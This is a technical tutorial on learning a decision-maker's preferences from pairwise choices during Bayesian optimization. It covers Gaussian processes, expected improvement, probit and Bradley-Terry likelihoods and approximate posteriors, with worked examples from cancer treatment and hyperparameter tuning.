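# Learning a Decision-Maker's Preferences from Pairwise Choices during Black-Box Optimization

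## The problem: searching on behalf of someone whose preferences are unknown

Preference learning in black-box optimization is a family of methods for finding the option a particular person would like best when testing an option is slow or expensive and the person cannot write down exactly what they want. "Black box" means that the optimizer can feed in an option and observe the result but has no formula linking the two. During the search, the optimizer runs trials to learn what each option does, and asks the person to choose between pairs of results to learn how they value them.

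*Multi-attribute Bayesian optimization with interactive preference learning* (Astudillo and Frazier, 2019) introduces the problem with a cancer patient looking for a treatment. Treatments differ in efficacy, side effects and cost. A computer simulator can predict all three from the patient's medical history, but each run takes a long time, so she cannot simulate every treatment. Her preferences are implicit; she may well know which of two predicted results she prefers but be unable to say how much efficacy she would give up to avoid a given side effect.

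A *design*, $x$, is one option that the optimizer can try, here a treatment. Its *outcome*, $y = f(x)$, is the vector of attributes that the simulator returns. The patient is the *decision-maker*, the person on whose behalf the optimizer searches. Her *utility function*, $U$, gives each outcome a number, so that she prefers design $x$ to design $x'$ exactly when $U(f(x)) > U(f(x'))$. The goal is to solve

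$$\max_{x} \; U(f(x))$$

when both $U$ and $f$ are unknown. Every value of $f$ costs a simulator run, and every fact about $U$ costs some of the patient's attention.

Researchers do estimate utility functions from earlier patients, but these may not be enough for a new patient. In *Patient Preferences for Post‐Radical Cystectomy Treatment in Muscle‐Invasive Bladder Cancer*, 101 people in Japan chose between hypothetical treatments. On average, they would have given up about 1.9 years of disease-free survival to lower the risk of serious side effects from 72% to 8%, and about as much to lower the yearly cost from 650,000 yen to 10,000.

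But averages like these can be a poor guide to one person's preferences. In *Patient preferences do matter*, Stamuli, Corry and Foss (2023) gave sixteen such choices to 561 breast cancer patients in six European countries and sorted the patients statistically into four groups. The largest group, 216 patients, did not care what the treatment cost them. Another 203 did care, and also disliked side effects and severe pain. A group of 53 leaned towards refusing treatment, and 89 preferred the more expensive options, perhaps because they took price as a sign of quality. Four groups are probably too few, since models with more groups fitted the data better, although the fitting procedure failed to converge on them. So the optimizer has to learn $U$ afresh for each person, or at least adjust it.

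The problem is easier if only one of the two functions is unknown. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026), for instance, assumes $U$ is known and uses an expert's comparisons as extra evidence about $f$.

### Ordinary Bayesian optimization

Suppose for now that each trial returns a single number, and higher is better. The standard tool for this case is Bayesian optimization. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) recommends it for functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate, have fewer than about 20 adjustable settings, and can be evaluated at most a few hundred times. The optimizer first tries a few designs spread over the range of possibilities and fits a statistical model to the results. It then uses the model to score untried designs, tries the one with the highest score, and refits the model with the new result included. It repeats these steps until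 no evaluations remain, then returns the best design found.

The statistical model is nearly always a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. For each design, it gives a normal distribution for the unknown value, with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. It computes these using a kernel, which sets how strongly the values of two designs correlate, usually more strongly the closer together the designs are. Suppose every design has mean 50 and standard deviation 10 before any trial, and the first trial returns 60. For a neighbouring design whose value has a correlation of 0.9 with that of the tested design, the mean rises to $50 + 0.9 \times 10 = 59$ and the standard deviation falls to $10\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2}$, about 4.4. For a distant design with a correlation of 0.1, the mean rises only to 51 and the standard deviation barely changes. When trials return several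 attributes at once, as the patient's simulator does, a multi-output Gaussian process gives a vector of means and a covariance matrix for each design.

The score that decides the next trial is the *acquisition function*. The most common one is *expected improvement*, which Frazier derives from a thought experiment. Imagine that one trial remains, and that afterwards the optimizer must return a design that it has tried. Let $f^*$ be the best value so far. If the new design comes out above $f^*$, the gain is the difference. If it comes out below, the gain is zero, because the old best is still there to return. Expected improvement is the average of this gain over everything the Gaussian process considers possible:

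$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, f(x) - f^*)\big] = \Delta\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \Delta = \mu(x) - f^*,$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ is short for $\sigma(x)$.

Expected improvement increases with both the predicted value and the uncertainty, so a design with a lower predicted value can score higher if it is uncertain enough. A design with a mean 0.3 above the current best and a standard deviation of 0.1 is almost certain to be an improvement, but a small one, and its expected improvement is 0.30. A design with a mean 0.5 below the current best and a standard deviation of 2 scores 0.57, so the optimizer tries that one. The rule is optimal only for the last trial. With several trials left, an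 exact calculation would have to look ahead through all of them, which is rarely feasible.

### Why ask for comparisons

To use any of this for the patient, the optimizer needs her utility function, a formula that combines efficacy, side effects and cost into one number. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues note in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) that decision-makers are often unable to supply one. Careful interviewing does not fully solve this. Chajewska, Koller and Parr write in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000) that different interview techniques give very different utilities for the same person, and that a significant share of people answer inconsistently even after training.

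The decision-maker could also score each outcome, say from 1 to 10. A score can carry more information than a comparison, which yields at most one bit, but this gives scoring only a limited advantage. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that, under standard models of how people answer, the error in the estimated qualities shrinks at the same rate for both methods as answers accumulate, apart from constant factors. The better method therefore depends on how noisy a single answer of each kind is. The theorem assumes a fixed list of items and pairs chosen in advance, so it applies only loosely to an optimizer that picks its questions as it goes. In the experiments in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), scores were often significantly noisier per answer, and comparisons gave more accurate estimates when their own noise was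 low enough.

The case that comparisons are easier than ratings is weaker than people tend to assume. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants judged how well captions fitted images, and comparing was not significantly faster than rating. They did find comparing more natural and less ambiguous, because rating often meant rereading a caption to place it on a scale of 1 to 5. With only eight people, these results are only suggestive. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) acknowledges that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, and recommends them for a rough early sorting. Comparisons are better for ordering the top contenders, which is the task late in a search, when most of the remaining designs are good.

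### Four ways to handle unknown preferences

The most direct method, the *point-estimate approach*, is to ask the patient to make a set of comparisons, fit the one utility function $\hat{U}$ that agrees best with her answers, and run ordinary Bayesian optimization on $\hat{U}(f(x))$ as though $\hat{U}$ were correct. It is simple and works with any existing optimizer. Astudillo and Frazier object that it has no protection against errors in $\hat{U}$. A handful of answers is compatible with many utility functions, but the optimizer uses every simulator run to optimize just one of them. The method also recommends a single treatment, whereas people often prefer to choose from several.

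Another option is to search without guessing the patient's trade-offs, so that a wrong guess cannot spoil the search. Multi-objective Bayesian optimization does this by mapping the *Pareto front*, the set of achievable outcomes that cannot be improved on one attribute without loss on another. The patient then picks her favourite point. This approach assumes that she wants as much as possible (or as little as possible) of every attribute, which is wrong for a drug whose concentration in the blood should stay near a target, an example from Lin and colleagues. The bigger difficulty is the size of the front. With two attributes, it is typically a curve, which ten designs might cover tolerably. With five, it is typically a four-dimensional surface, and the same spacing takes roughly ten thousand designs. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*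 (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in brachytherapy for cervical cancer, a form of internal radiation treatment. The clinician has to trade radiation to the tumour against radiation to the bladder and other healthy organs. Computing enough plans to cover the whole range of trade-offs could take hours, and the patient may be under anaesthesia while the clinician decides.

In *preferential Bayesian optimization*, the decision-maker compares two designs, and the optimizer learns utility directly as a function of the design, without modelling the outcomes. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) calls each comparison a "duel" and uses a Gaussian process to model the probability that one design beats another. In *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026), every design has a hidden utility, each comparison adds random noise to both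 utilities, and the optimizer observes only which sum is larger. This method is the natural choice when there is no useful outcome to measure between the design and the judgement, as when someone adjusts a computer-generated material until it looks right. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, observe that many practical settings allow only such comparisons.

The patient sees the predicted efficacy, side effects and cost, but the model does not use this information, which is why Astudillo and Frazier expect such methods to need many questions. Questions can also take time to answer. When an engineer tunes a controller by this method, as in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026), each comparison requires two new experiments, and the engineer has to wait for both.

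Astudillo and Frazier model $f$ and $U$ separately. They use a Gaussian process for $f$, updated with trial results, and a probability distribution over utility functions for $U$, updated with the patient's answers. They call this distribution the *belief about utility*. The optimizer then looks for designs that are good across the utility functions that are still likely, using a version of expected improvement that averages over both unknowns (they call it EI-UU). Compared with mapping the Pareto front, this approach can concentrate trials on the part that the patient seems to care about. However, it takes some of her time, requires more computation, and relies on an assumption about what shapes her utility function might take, for instance that it is a weighted sum of the attributes. Researchers are still trying different assumptions. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes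 for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which deals with four or more objectives, assumes that the decision-maker's utility follows one of a small number of typical patterns and learns the patterns from pairwise answers.

In its basic form the method runs as follows:

1. Try a few designs at random and record their outcomes.
2. Show the decision-maker two of these outcomes and ask which she prefers.
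3. Update the belief about utility with her answer.
4. Try the design with the highest acquisition score under the current belief.
5. Update the Gaussian process with the new outcome, and return to step 2 until the budget of trials runs out.
6. Offer her a *menu* of the designs tried, and let her choose.

Astudillo and Frazier shorten the menu by leaving out any design that another tried design Pareto-dominates. They judge a search by the utility of the best design on the menu, $\max_i U(f(x_i))$, averaged over possible decision-makers. By this standard, the optimizer has to put at least one treatment that the patient would like very much on the menu, but it doesn't have to work out exactly what she wants. The standard assumes that she picks correctly at the end, which may be optimistic if the menu is long. Lin and colleagues suggest using the learned utility function to rank the menu for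 her.

### Origins in adaptive utility elicitation

The idea of acting on a belief about someone's utility function predates its use in Bayesian optimization. Chajewska and colleagues worked on prenatal testing, where a woman weighs the risk that a test causes a miscarriage against the value of knowing whether the fetus has a chromosomal abnormality such as Down's syndrome. Their model had 108 possible outcomes, too many to ask about one by one. They treated the woman's utilities as random variables, with a starting distribution estimated from other women. Their program computed the best action under the current belief and stopped if the expected loss from taking it was small enough. Otherwise, it asked the question that was expected to improve the decision most, then updated the belief. The questions were "standard gambles" rather than comparisons of two outcomes. In each, the woman chose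 between getting an outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise.

They tested the program on utility functions that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women. For a decision with 108 outcomes, it needed an average of only 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, under a looser stopping rule, and 5.9 to 9.0 under a stricter one. But the answers came from the stored utility functions, so the test could not show how the program handles a person who hesitates or contradicts herself. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) added wrong answers and a penalty for each question to the theory. He also planned the questions as a whole sequence, because two answers together can change a decision that neither would change alone.

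In both of these papers, the decisions form a finite list, and the probability of each outcome under each decision is already known. For the cancer patient, the optimizer has to estimate outcomes one simulator run at a time, and which runs are worth doing depends on what she has said so far.

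## How one answer changes the belief about utility

When the patient says which of two predicted results she prefers, the optimizer should shift weight towards the utility functions that make her answer likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Astudillo and Frazier describe each candidate utility function by a set of parameters $\theta$, such as the weights on the attributes. If $p(\theta)$ is the belief before any questions, then the belief after $m$ answers is

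$$p(\theta \mid a_1,\dots,a_m) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\,\prod_{i=1}^{m} L\big(a_i;\; U(y_i;\theta)-U(y_i';\theta)\big).$$

Here $y_i$ and $y_i'$ are the two outcomes in question $i$, and $a_i$ is her answer. The likelihood, $L$, is the probability that someone with parameters $\theta$ would give that answer. It depends on the two utilities only through their difference. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that her mistakes on different questions are independent, which would be wrong if, say, she misread the scale for side effects throughout.

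The resulting distribution may have no convenient formula. Astudillo and Frazier don't need one, because their optimizer only uses random samples from it.

### A worked example

Take three options with two attributes each, where more of either attribute is better. Option A has the outcome (1, 0), B has (0, 1), and C has (0.55, 0.55). Assume the decision-maker's utility is $w y_1 + (1-w) y_2$, where $w$ is the unknown weight she puts on the first attribute. Then A is worth $w$ to her, B is worth $1-w$, and C is worth 0.55 whatever $w$ is. Before she answers any questions, the belief about $w$ is uniform on [0, 1], with a mean of 0.5.

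She says she prefers A to B. If she never makes mistakes, then $w > 1-w$, so $w$ is above 0.5. The belief is now uniform on [0.5, 1], with a mean of 0.75.

Next, the optimizer asks her to compare A with a hypothetical outcome (0.75, 0.75). This outcome is worth 0.75 for any $w$, so her answer shows whether $w$ is above or below 0.75. If she chooses A, the belief becomes uniform on [0.75, 1], with a mean of 0.875. Otherwise it becomes uniform on [0.5, 0.75], with a mean of 0.625. Either answer halves the interval. Comparing A with C would have split the interval at 0.55, and the optimizer could already have predicted with 90% confidence that she would choose A.

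If she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time (an illustrative figure), the likelihood of "A over B" is 0.9 for values of $w$ above 0.5 and 0.1 for values below. After that answer, the mean of $w$ is $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.70$. If she then prefers A to (0.75, 0.75), the mean rises to 0.84, and there is still a 2% chance that $w$ is below 0.5.

The difference between 0.70 and 0.75 is small, but allowing for errors matters much more when she makes one. Suppose that $w$ is 0.4 and she picks A by mistake. Under the error-free likelihood, 0.4 then has probability zero, and no later answer can change that. If she corrects herself and says "B over A", no value of $w$ fits both answers, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Under the 10% error rate, the two answers cancel, and the belief returns to uniform on [0, 1]. Astudillo and Frazier used the error-free likelihood in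 their experiments for simplicity. This did no harm because their simulated decision-makers never made mistakes, but it would be risky with a real patient.

### Close calls

A flat error rate is not very realistic either, because it makes the patient as likely to choose wrongly between a cure and a placebo as between two nearly identical treatments. Most models instead make errors more likely when the utilities are closer.

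The probit likelihood, which goes back to the psychologist Thurstone, assumes that she perceives each utility with some random error and picks the option that seems better. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, give both errors a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, so that

$$P(y \text{ over } y') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{U(y)-U(y')}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

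where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because the two errors add up. Wu and Gardner define $\sigma$ as the noise in the difference instead, so they have no $\sqrt{2}$, and the reader has to check which convention a paper follows before comparing noise levels. In Thurstone's model as *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives it, each option can have its own noise level. This would suit a patient who finds unfamiliar side effects harder to judge than familiar ones.

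The logistic likelihood, or Bradley-Terry model, is

$$P(y \text{ over } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(y)-U(y'))}}.$$

It follows from the same reasoning if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024, *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*).

In the running example, the utilities of A and B differ by $2w-1$. The table shows the probability, under each likelihood, that the decision-maker prefers A. For the last two likelihoods, the noise in the utility difference has a standard deviation of 0.5.

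| True $w$ | Error-free | Flat 10% errors | Probit | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

After the answer "A over B", $w = 0.55$ is nine times as probable as $w = 0.45$ under the flat model. It is only 1.4 times as probable under the probit model, because both answers were almost equally likely for either value of $w$. But the mean of $w$ under the probit model is 0.69, almost the same as under the flat model, even though the probit decision-maker would be wrong about 20% of the time on average. Most of her mistakes happen when $w$ is near 0.5, where they have little effect on the estimate.

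The probit and logistic likelihoods give similar probabilities for close calls, so the choice between them rarely matters there, but it matters more for blunders. When the difference in utility is four times the standard deviation of the noise, the probability of a wrong answer is about 3 in 100,000 under the probit model and 70 in 100,000 under the logistic. A single absurd answer, perhaps from a misclick, can therefore shift the belief much further under the probit model. One remedy is to assume that some answers are pure guesses. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) models a language model's choice as a fair coin flip with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise as following the Bradley-Terry model. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the probability of a wrong answer is at least 10%, however large the difference in utility. The flat model in the running example is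 the special case in which every answer that is not a guess is correct.

*Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) provides some evidence that a wrong noise model does limited harm. Its method assumes Bradley-Terry answers with a fixed noise level, and the results were fairly robust when the experiments varied the true type and level of noise on three two-dimensional test problems. This is only indirect evidence for the patient's optimizer, because the method was meant to estimate a probability density, not to find a best design.

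Another way to handle close comparisons is to let the decision-maker say that she can't tell. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a model by the psychologist Luce, in which she states a preference only if the utilities differ by more than a threshold $\delta$, the "just noticeable difference". If $\delta = 0.2$ in the running example, "can't tell" between A and B means that $w$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. This answer shrinks the interval to a fifth of its original width, so it is more informative than "A over B", which leaves the interval from 0.6 to 1. But the model requires a value for $\delta$, either known in advance or learned. Astudillo and Frazier also allow the answer "indifferent", but under their error-free likelihood it means exactly equal utilities, so it would fix $w$ at 0.5.

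If the interviewer insists on a choice between two options the decision-maker can't tell apart, the decision-maker has to guess. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) interprets the probit likelihood as a model of these forced choices, which are the source of the noise.

All of these models assume that the answers come from a single utility function and that contradictions are noise, which is not always right. Benavoli and Azzimonti give the example of someone choosing a room temperature who wants one temperature for exercise and another for relaxing. Her answers may contradict each other because she has two utility functions, and asking more questions won't average out the contradictions.

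### Utility functions with no fixed formula

A weighted sum is easy to learn because it has few parameters, but it can't represent every reasonable preference. Suppose the decision-maker dislikes extremes and prefers the balanced outcome (0.45, 0.45) to both A and B. No value of $w$ allows this, because the balanced outcome is always worth 0.45 and at least one of A and B is always worth 0.5 or more. The optimizer would have to treat at least one of her answers as an error, and asking more questions would not correct this.

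Chu and Ghahramani place a Gaussian process prior on the utility function, so they don't have to choose a formula for it. Before the first question, the utilities of any list of outcomes have a joint normal distribution. Because the kernel correlates the utilities of similar outcomes, an answer about one pair also changes the belief about outcomes that the decision-maker has never seen. In preferential Bayesian optimization, the inputs are designs instead of outcomes, but the mathematics is the same.

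Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate this with an imaginary person, Alice, whose utility for room temperature has three peaks. They generated her answers to 19 comparisons of whole-number temperatures between 10°C and 25°C, none of which involved 18°C. From these answers, the model could not determine whether she would prefer 20°C to 18°C. After 40 comparisons, none of them between those two temperatures, it correctly gave a probability of nearly 1 that she would. Forty questions is a lot for a single attribute, and a real patient has several. A weighted sum would need fewer questions but could not fit three peaks.

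The Gaussian process also doesn't use facts that are obvious to a person, such as that more efficacy is better if nothing else changes. Moss, Astfalck and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Gaussian Processes on Almost Anything*, added this kind of assumption to the standard model and got better optimization results on all six of their test functions. Astudillo and Frazier use fixed formulas because their optimizer repeatedly evaluates random utility functions drawn from the belief, which can be slow when the functions have no simple formula.

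### The exact effect of one answer

With a Gaussian process and the probit likelihood, there is an exact formula for how a single answer changes the expected utility of any outcome. Wu and Gardner derive it as follows. Let $D = U(y_1) - U(y_2) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise in the comparison, with mean 0 and variance 1. The decision-maker prefers $y_1$ exactly when $D$ is positive. Before she answers, $D$ and the utility of any other outcome $y$ have a joint normal distribution, so the problem is to find the mean of one normal variable given that another is positive. The answer is

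$$\mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid y_1 \text{ over } y_2] = \mu(y) + \frac{\varphi(\tau)}{\Phi(\tau)} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Cov}[U(y),\, U(y_1)-U(y_2)]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[U(y_1)-U(y_2)]+1}},$$

where $\mu(y)$ is the expected utility before the answer, $\varphi$ is again the standard normal density, and $\tau$ is the expected difference $\mu(y_1)-\mu(y_2)$ divided by the same square root.

Suppose the two utilities are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $\tau = 0$ and $\varphi(0)/\Phi(0) = 0.399/0.5 = 0.798$. The variance of $D$ is $1+1+1 = 3$, so its standard deviation is 1.73. The covariance with $D$ is 1 for the winner's utility and −1 for the loser's. The winner's expected utility therefore rises by $0.798/1.73 = 0.46$, and the loser's falls by 0.46. The expected value of $D$ rises by 1.38, with the remaining 0.46 coming from the noise, because the winner may have been better than expected,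 the loser may have been worse, or the choice may have been due to luck.

Suppose a third outcome's utility has variance 1, a correlation of 0.8 with the winner's utility, and no correlation with the loser's. Its expected utility rises by $0.8 \times 0.46 = 0.37$. If its utility correlates equally with both, its expected utility does not change.

A surprising answer changes the expected utilities more than an unsurprising one. Suppose the first outcome's expected utility is 2 higher than the second's before the decision-maker answers. If she prefers the first, its expected utility rises by only 0.14, but if she prefers the second, its expected utility rises by 0.95.

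Ryzhov (2026), in *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning*, gives a matching formula for the variances and covariances. Write $\lambda$ for $\varphi(\tau)/\Phi(\tau)$. The variance of $U(y)$ falls by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[U(y),\, U(y_1)-U(y_2)]^2}{\mathrm{Var}[U(y_1)-U(y_2)]+1}\;\lambda(\lambda+\tau).$$

The factor $\lambda(\lambda+\tau)$ is always between 0 and 1, so even a surprising answer never increases the variance. In the example with two independent utilities, the factor is 0.64 and each variance falls from 1 to 0.79. If the decision-maker had stated the size of the difference, with the same noise, the factor would have been 1 and each variance would have fallen to 0.67. Her choice therefore gives 64% of the reduction that a number would have given. That is a lot for one bit, though the share is lower when the optimizer can already predict the answer.

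### After the first answer

The formulas for one answer assume that the utilities have a normal distribution beforehand, but after that answer they no longer do. The belief about two utilities starts as a bell-shaped hill over a plane, and an error-free answer cuts off the part of the hill on one side of the line where the utilities are equal. Benavoli and Azzimonti show that after several error-free answers, the belief is a normal distribution with a straight cut for each answer. With probit noise, the cuts are gradual instead of sharp. The belief becomes lopsided because an answer makes it unlikely that the winner is much worse than the loser, but the winner could still be much better.

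Chu and Ghahramani use *Laplace's approximation*, which replaces the lopsided distribution with a normal one. It finds the utilities at the peak, centres the normal distribution on them, and matches its spread to the curvature there. They prove that finding the peak is a convex problem, so an ordinary optimizer can't get stuck at a lower peak. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of different outcomes in the comparisons, which is manageable for the few dozen questions a patient might answer. Moss and colleagues describe this combination of probit likelihood and Laplace's approximation as the standard preference model, and recent methods such as *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* still use it.

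Laplace's approximation uses the peak of the belief as its mean, but the peak and mean of a lopsided distribution differ. In the example with two independent utilities, the winner's utility is 0.38 at the peak, while its exact expected utility is 0.46. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, argue that Laplace's approximation is usually very poor for preferences. They prove that the exact belief is a *skew Gaussian process*, a generalization of the Gaussian process with extra parameters for lopsidedness. In their experiments, optimizers that used the exact belief found good designs faster than those that used Laplace's approximation, and took less computing time.

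Yet *DT-PBO* (2025), which proposes a tree-based alternative to Gaussian processes, calls the skew Gaussian process computationally intractable. The two claims are compatible. The exact belief has a formula, but evaluating it requires computing a normal probability in as many dimensions as there are answers, which is hard. Drawing samples is much easier. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga build each sample from an ordinary normal part and a part that satisfies the cuts. The second part takes more computation, but they can reuse it for every new outcome the optimizer wants to evaluate. In *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, sampling also covers the uncertainty about the kernel's settings. Samples are enough for methods like Astudillo and Frazier's, but many acquisition functions have a simple formula only when the belief is normal, which is probably one reason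 approximations persist.

*Expectation propagation* also produces a normal distribution. It replaces the likelihood of each answer with a normal-shaped factor, chosen to give the right mean and variance rather than to fit the peak, and cycles through the answers until the factors stop changing. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020), a second paper by Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, cites an earlier comparison on classification problems that found expectation propagation more accurate than Laplace's approximation and only slightly slower. In the paper's own experiments, the exact belief did better than both.

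The method that needs the least computation applies the one-answer formulas after every answer. Each time, the optimizer replaces the resulting distribution with a normal one that has the same mean and covariance, and uses that as the starting point for the next answer. An update takes about as much computation as adding a numerical measurement to an ordinary Gaussian process. Each step builds on the errors of earlier steps, but Ryzhov proved that the estimates can still converge to the truth if the optimizer chooses its questions suitably. Comparing options that are far apart reduces uncertainty but lets errors build up, while comparing options that are close together stabilizes the estimates. In Ryzhov's method, the optimizer therefore picks an informative pair, then randomly chooses to ask about either that pair or another pair on the line between its two options.

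The proof also bounds *simple regret*, the gap between the best achievable utility and the utility of the best design found, when learning from comparisons alone. For one choice of kernel smoothness and ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ after $n$ comparisons, compared with $n^{-3/8}$ after $n$ noisy numerical measurements. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, or about 6 times as many measurements. Ryzhov leaves open whether a better proof could bring the two rates closer. These rates describe long-run behavior, and ten answers from a patient are far too few to reach it.

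### What comparisons cannot reveal

Pairwise answers do not determine the level or scale of a utility function. Adding 100 to the utility of every outcome leaves the differences between them unchanged, so it does not affect the answers. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) states this for the logistic likelihood, and it also holds for the probit. If all the utilities and the noise double, every probability stays the same. Researchers therefore fix both the level and the scale by convention. Wu and Gardner start with a mean of zero everywhere and set the standard deviation of the noise to 1, so a difference of 2 in their model means only twice that standard deviation.

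Error-free answers reveal even less, since they depend only on the ranking. Suppose three treatments have utilities of either 0, 1 and 10 or 0, 9 and 10. A patient who never makes mistakes gives the same answers in both cases, however many questions the optimizer asks. The ranking would be enough to choose a treatment if the optimizer knew every treatment's outcome, but the outcome of an untried treatment is uncertain, so the optimizer also needs to know how far apart the utilities are. For example, an equal chance of the best and worst treatments has an expected utility of 5, so the patient should choose it over the middle treatment if the middle treatment has a utility of 1, but not if it has a utility of 9.

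If the answers don't determine the spacing, the optimizer's assumptions have to. In the running example, the weighted sum fixes the value of C at 0.55 before the decision-maker answers any questions. With a Gaussian process, the spacing depends on the kernel. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon show a case in which a function learned from 30 error-free comparisons reproduces the preferences but has a visibly different shape from the true function.

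Noise in the answers helps to estimate how much two options differ in utility. Under the probit model, a decision-maker who chooses the first option 84% of the time has a utility difference equal to one standard deviation of the noise, and one who chooses it 98% of the time has a difference of about two. But this works only if the noise model is right, and it equates how strongly she prefers an option with how easily she can tell the two apart. A patient may care enormously about a side effect but find its description confusing, and her inconsistent answers would then make it look unimportant.

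Standard gambles, which Chajewska and colleagues used in prenatal testing, measure the spacing between utilities directly. If the patient is indifferent between the middle treatment and a lottery that gives the best one with probability 0.9 and the worst one otherwise, then the middle treatment has a utility of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This question is harder to answer than which of two results she prefers. An optimizer that uses only comparisons has to choose a scale for each utility function it considers possible. This choice affects the average over those functions, because functions on a larger scale count for more.

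## Searching under the whole belief or under one estimate

Optimizing a single estimate of the patient's utility function is simpler than averaging over the whole belief, and in one common situation it works just as well.

### The case for a single estimate

Suppose the estimate $\hat U$ is a weighted sum of the attributes. The Gaussian process gives a joint normal distribution for the attributes of an untried design, so their weighted sum is also normal and the standard formula for expected improvement applies. When the decision-maker answers another comparison, only the weights change.

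Lee and colleagues use this approach to tune the settings of neural networks. In Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning*, the optimizer trains many networks a little at a time, pausing some and resuming others. More training tends to raise accuracy but costs money, and users differ in how much they are willing to spend. The utility function is

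$$U(b, y) = y - \alpha\,(b/B)^c,$$

where $y$ is the best accuracy so far, $b$ is the budget spent, $B$ is the maximum budget, and $c$ is 1, 2 or 0.5. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how much the user minds the cost. With $c = 1$, a user with $\alpha = 1/4$ would spend another tenth of the budget only if it raised accuracy by at least 2.5 percentage points. For a user with $\alpha = 1/64$, a gain of 0.16 points would be enough.

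The user compares pairs of results that differ in accuracy and cost, and $\alpha$ is estimated as the value that makes the user's answers most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. About 30 pairs were enough to recover the utility function if its true form was in a small set of candidates. The optimizer then uses the fitted function to choose which network to train next and when to stop. Each step took between 0.23 and 1.52 seconds on average, depending on the benchmark, while a single pass through the training data can take 90 seconds for a common image network. However, in the main experiments Lee and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $c$ themselves instead of fitting them, so the results don't show how much an error in the fitted utility would harm the search.

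Small errors in the estimated preferences often reduce utility only slightly. Suppose the best achievable outcomes form a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the decision-maker's true weight on the first attribute is 0.6. The best outcome gives her a utility of 0.721. If the optimizer estimates the weight as 0.5, it picks a slightly different outcome and she loses 0.014. An estimate of 0.55 halves the error but cuts the loss to 0.003, about a quarter as much, because utility is nearly flat around its maximum. So when answers are plentiful, the remaining error soon stops mattering. This argument relies on a smooth curve of options. If there are only a few very different options, a small change in the estimate can change which one the optimizer picks.

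### When one estimate loses nothing

Suppose the patient will answer no more questions, and at the end of the search the optimizer will give her a single treatment instead of a menu. If the beliefs about $U$ and $f$ are independent, the expected utility of a design is

$$\mathbb{E}[U(f(x))] = \mathbb{E}[\bar U(f(x))], \qquad \bar U(y) = \mathbb{E}[U(y)].$$

Here $\bar U$, the average utility function, gives each outcome its average utility under the belief. Since no more answers will come, $\bar U$ stays the same for the rest of the search. The optimizer can therefore treat it as the patient's true utility function without losing any expected utility, however uncertain the belief is.

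This is a standard rule for choosing under a belief about utility. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) states it for known outcomes, and Lin and colleagues argue for it when the optimizer can offer only one outcome. In the running example, $w$ has a mean of 0.5 before the decision-maker answers any questions. Options A and B are each worth 0.5 on average and C is worth 0.55, so the optimizer should pick C.

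The tuning problem is close to this situation, because the user ends up with one trained network and can't get the money back. The utility function is also linear in $\alpha$, so if $c$ is known, the average utility function is the one with the average $\alpha$.

But the point-estimate approach often uses the most probable utility function instead of the average one. Suppose $w$ is 1 with probability 0.4, 0.2 with probability 0.3, and 0.1 with probability 0.3. A is best under the most probable value, $w = 1$, but its average worth is the mean of $w$, 0.49, which is less than C's.

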